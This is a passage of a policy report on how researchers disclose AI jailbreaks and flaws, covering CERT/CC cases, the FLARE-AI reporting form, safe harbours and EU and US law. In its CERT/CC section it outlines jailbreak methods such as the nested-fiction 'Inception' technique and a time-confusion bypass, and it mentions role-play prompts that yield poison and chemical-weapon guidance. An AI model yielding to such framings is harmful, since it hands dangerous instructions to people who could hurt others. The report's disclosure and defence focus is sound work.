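Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools in Google's products. They could mark an answer as "Offensive/Unsafe", but got no acknowledgement and could not follow what happened next. Google also has a form for unlawful content, which carries a warning that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Both tools are designed for reporting a particular answer, so the researcher has nowhere to explain the role play, the detail engineers would most need.

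Researchers can explain a finding more fully by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. xAI may have read the message and acted on it, but Barton-Cooper had no way to know.

Anthropic also accepts jailbreak reports by email and has a public form for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to send a jailbreak about weapons therefore seems too strong in Anthropic's case. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but the promise is in its policy on security vulnerabilities, so it may not apply to jailbreaks.

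A researcher who uses these channels has to write to all four companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks for this when a vulnerability affects several AI services. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Companies can also warn one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has arranged an agreement for sharing such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it.

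### What happened when CERT/CC took the case

CERT/CC has already handled a case much like this one. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two methods that worked on several companies' models with almost the same wording. In the first, called "Inception", the user asked a model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where the safeguards did not apply. This method affected products from eight companies. In the second, which affected products from seven companies, the user asked a model how it should not answer a request, then switched between forbidden and ordinary questions.

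CERT/CC notified five companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published its note on April 25, which gave the first five companies 50 days and X only 17. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but does not list Microsoft among the companies notified.

According to CERT/CC, various companies changed their services to block the jailbreaks. But its note includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC reports receiving no statement from the other six companies listed. A coordinator that tells competitors about a shared flaw therefore has no way to make them explain what they did about it.

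CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but warned that the risk was greater because they affected so many systems. It has also published a jailbreak that affects a single company. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes how questions about a historical period could confuse ChatGPT. Jailbreaks that most bounties refuse can therefore enter the same public record as conventional vulnerabilities.

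CERT/CC would be a less obvious place to report bias or an invented contract date, because its form is for vulnerabilities. The AI Incident Database has a wider scope and accepts anonymous reports, but it has no process for passing them to the companies concerned.

Researchers can also publish a jailbreak themselves. Longpre told Stanford HAI that people currently either email flaws discreetly to the developer, who may never mention them again, or post them on social media, and that neither approach ensures a fix. Publishing may get a quick response, but it also gives attackers a working prompt. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking so they can design explosives and plan attacks.

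### FLARE-AI's survey and its single form

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI so that a researcher could reach all these recipients with one report. Of the 12 existing systems they compared, four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google) and three to the security organisations CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. The other five are Mozilla's 0DIN, an OECD reporting framework, and three public collections of AI failures, including the AI Incident Database.

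Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They included nine people from AI developers, 14 academics and three people from bounty platforms. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had really found. The team identified five problems and designed a response to each:

| Problem | What the team found | FLARE-AI's response |
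|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find and poorly explained | Many AI researchers did not know about existing channels | A guide to 15 reporting systems and when to use them |
| Scopes and categories differ | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three | One form for every kind of flaw or incident |
| Forms ask for different details | Most ask for the model's name but not its version or how the reporter used it | Six required fields, with up to 30 in total |
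| Reports stay with the first recipient | Little evidence that developers share reports with competitors | One report that can go to many recipients |
| Some evidence is illegal to possess | Only the AI Incident Database's form had guidance on child sexual abuse material | A question about this material at the start, with directions to the right authorities |

Of the 12 existing systems, three accept anonymous reports, nine have a route to publication, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations. The lack of evidence for sharing between developers suggests that having such a process does not mean reports will be shared.

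The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The researcher with the poison recipe would answer no, yes and no, so the finding would be treated as a vulnerability. The researcher would then answer questions on topics such as the attack and how to reproduce it, but not those meant only for incidents.

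The researcher next selects the four affected assistants, describes the role play and adds evidence. FLARE-AI uses these answers to suggest recipients, which could include all four developers, CERT/CC and a public database. The researcher can change the selection, or download the report and send it themselves. The file has a standard structure that other organisations' software can read, and FLARE-AI can convert it to the format CERT/CC uses. FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports, which would attract attackers.

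Some changes to the form came directly from the consultation. Academics pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation may do little harm to one user but a lot across a society, so the form now asks about individual and societal harm separately. The team also renamed the "policy violations" section "potential policy violations", because the original name sounded as if the reporter was admitting to wrongdoing.

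### Adoption so far

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it opened on July 1, 2026. Zhu and colleagues said it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advised on the design, but that does not commit them to respond to reports. Carnegie Mellon University describes CERT/CC as positioned to be a link in the reporting chain.

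It is too early to know whether the form leads to more reports or quicker fixes. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. Most of the people they consulted worked in North America or Europe.

If the form succeeds, it could also add to the triage problem, because someone could send a worthless AI-written report to a dozen companies as easily as to one. Security researchers warned the team about large numbers of reports that differ only slightly in their prompts, and suggested software that detects reports with similar meanings as well as identical text. Without something like this, the companies with the longest queues would have good reason not to connect.

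### The legal risks of testing safeguards

Safety testers can get into trouble just for testing. To find out whether an assistant will explain how to make a poison, someone has to ask it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that probing for harmful output violates developers' usage policies. A company could close the tester's account, which would end the research and cut the tester off from a tool they may need for other work. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening account bans.

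Terms of service can also restrict how researchers collect evidence. Bugcrowd notes that these terms may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. A researcher comparing salary suggestions across 1,000 pairs of questions would probably need a script, so the terms could hinder the systematic studies that companies say they want instead of reports of single bad answers.

Anti-hacking law is a more serious but less certain worry. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", as quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so a company could still sue.

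US copyright law creates a similar doubt. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works, with limited exemptions for security research. It is unclear how far the prohibition or the exemptions apply to a model's safeguards. HackerOne cites several calls to protect AI researchers, including one from a chairman of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, who asked the Copyright Office to extend the security exemption to AI safety research.

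Researchers face the greatest legal risk with child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. Possessing it can be a strict liability offence, so good intentions are no defence. A researcher who discovers that an image generator will produce such material cannot safely attach the proof that a bounty programme normally requires, and even saving it may be a crime. A company's safe harbour cannot remove this risk, because companies cannot waive criminal law.

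Child safety organisations advised Longpre and colleagues to split such a report in two. The evidence would go to a specialist body such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and a version without sensitive material could go through FLARE-AI. The team chose a stricter design that stops the standard submission and directs the person to the authorities.

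### When an excluded finding loses its safe harbour

Companies that invite jailbreak reports do not always protect the people who send them. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy excludes "adversarial testing of our models" and problems with model responses, but welcomes jailbreak reports at a separate email address. Its safe harbour covers people who research and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy's terms.

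A jailbreaker could argue that they followed the policy's instructions. Anthropic could answer that the policy does not cover their kind of testing, and Anthropic reserves the "sole determination" of who qualifies. A lawsuit against someone who accepted an invitation seems unlikely. But in the clause, Anthropic promises only not to take legal action, so even a researcher who qualifies might lose their account.

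Anthropic's security bounty rules, published on May 7, 2026, use nearly the same arrangement. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope and should be reported to a separate email address, and the safe harbour covers research that follows the policy. IBM (2025) offers a safe harbour for good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability", which would protect someone looking for a leak between tenants, but it is unclear whether it would protect someone looking for bias.

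These exclusions make the best available figures hard to interpret. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that do not. Only about one in five of the 264 vendors has such a clause, since many have no policy at all.

Policies that mention AI are more complete in general, so the gap between 67% and 18% does not show that vendors added safe-harbour clauses to protect AI researchers. For example, 65% of these policies specify how quickly the vendor will respond, compared with 31% of the others. The difference for safe harbours is the largest of the 15 elements in the study, so general completeness may not explain all of it. But a policy counted in the 67% can still exclude jailbreaks from its protection, as Anthropic's may.

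The policies are often vague about the law as well. Among those that do not mention AI, 36% tell researchers to comply with legal requirements, but three quarters of these name no particular law. Researchers must then work out which laws apply, possibly in several countries, before testing an AI system.

### Protection without payment

HackerOne has tried to separate legal protection from bounty scope. On January 20, 2026, it introduced a safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against researchers for this work, to grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and to support them if a third party brings a claim against them over authorised work.

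This safe harbour covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs, and HackerOne says that adopting it does not change a programme's scope. A company that adopts it could therefore refuse to pay for the poison recipe but still promise not to sue the person who found it.

HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research has two limits. First, companies have to choose it, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default in every new programme. Second, it covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher testing the same role-play prompt on assistants from four companies would need all four to grant protection. If one of those assistants ran on a fifth company's model, the assistant's vendor could not promise anything on that company's behalf.

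HackerOne also recommends that companies not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. Anthropic keeps the decision about good faith for itself. The AI safe harbour field is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has adopted the new terms.

Anthropic has been more open about hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can report them through its unpaid channel without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies. Anthropic's paid biology programme requires an agreement that forbids both without permission, so a researcher who wants to warn several companies may be better off using the unpaid channel.

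Some people stay out of the paid programmes for this reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty but thought signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". They recommend agreements that keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let testers warn governments and other developers and, after a fix, describe their work in general terms.

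They also want an independent clearinghouse that would take reports all year, grade them, notify every affected company at once and pay researchers from a shared fund. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to route standard reports, along with legal protection and bounties for flaws. CERT/CC and FLARE-AI provide parts of this, but neither has money to pay researchers or the power to make a company respond.

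### What the law requires of companies

The EU's AI Act mostly covers companies' reports to regulators rather than researchers' reports to companies. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers may show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as voluntary.

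Article 73 contains a similar reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2026, the EU postponed the obligations for these systems through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports the law's publication, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. The reporting duty presumably has little practical effect on these systems until those dates.

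The amendment also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of any system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That office, instead of national authorities, will receive reports of serious incidents involving such systems.

Harmful output falls under the EU AI Act's incident-reporting duties only if it leads to serious harm, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or major disruption of critical infrastructure. If someone used a model's poison recipe to kill, the developer might have to report it. A researcher who merely obtained the recipe has found a hazard, and the incident-reporting articles don't require the company to tell the AI Office about it.

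One new rule does deal with output directly. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick, the ban covers systems made for this purpose and those where such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the safeguards are inadequate. The ban does not require companies to accept outside reports, but a company that had ignored a report of a reliable way to produce such output would probably find it harder to argue that its safeguards were reasonable.

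The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring companies to listen, since manufacturers will need a disclosure policy. The text adopted in 2024 requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents from September 11, 2026. Most other duties, including the disclosure policy, begin on December 11, 2027. The Act covers cybersecurity in products with digital elements, so an injection that steals files through an installed app could qualify, but a biased or dangerous answer probably would not. Some purely online services may also fall outside it.

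In the United States, a similar duty covers civilian federal agencies and federal IT contractors, but not AI companies in general. Longpre and colleagues list the US AI Action Plan among the frameworks beginning to mandate incident reporting, although the plan is a policy document, not a law.

California went further with SB 53, signed in September 2025. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and requires that office to set up a way for the public to report them too. The law defines these incidents mainly as events such as deaths and injuries from catastrophic risks, so a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm would probably not count.
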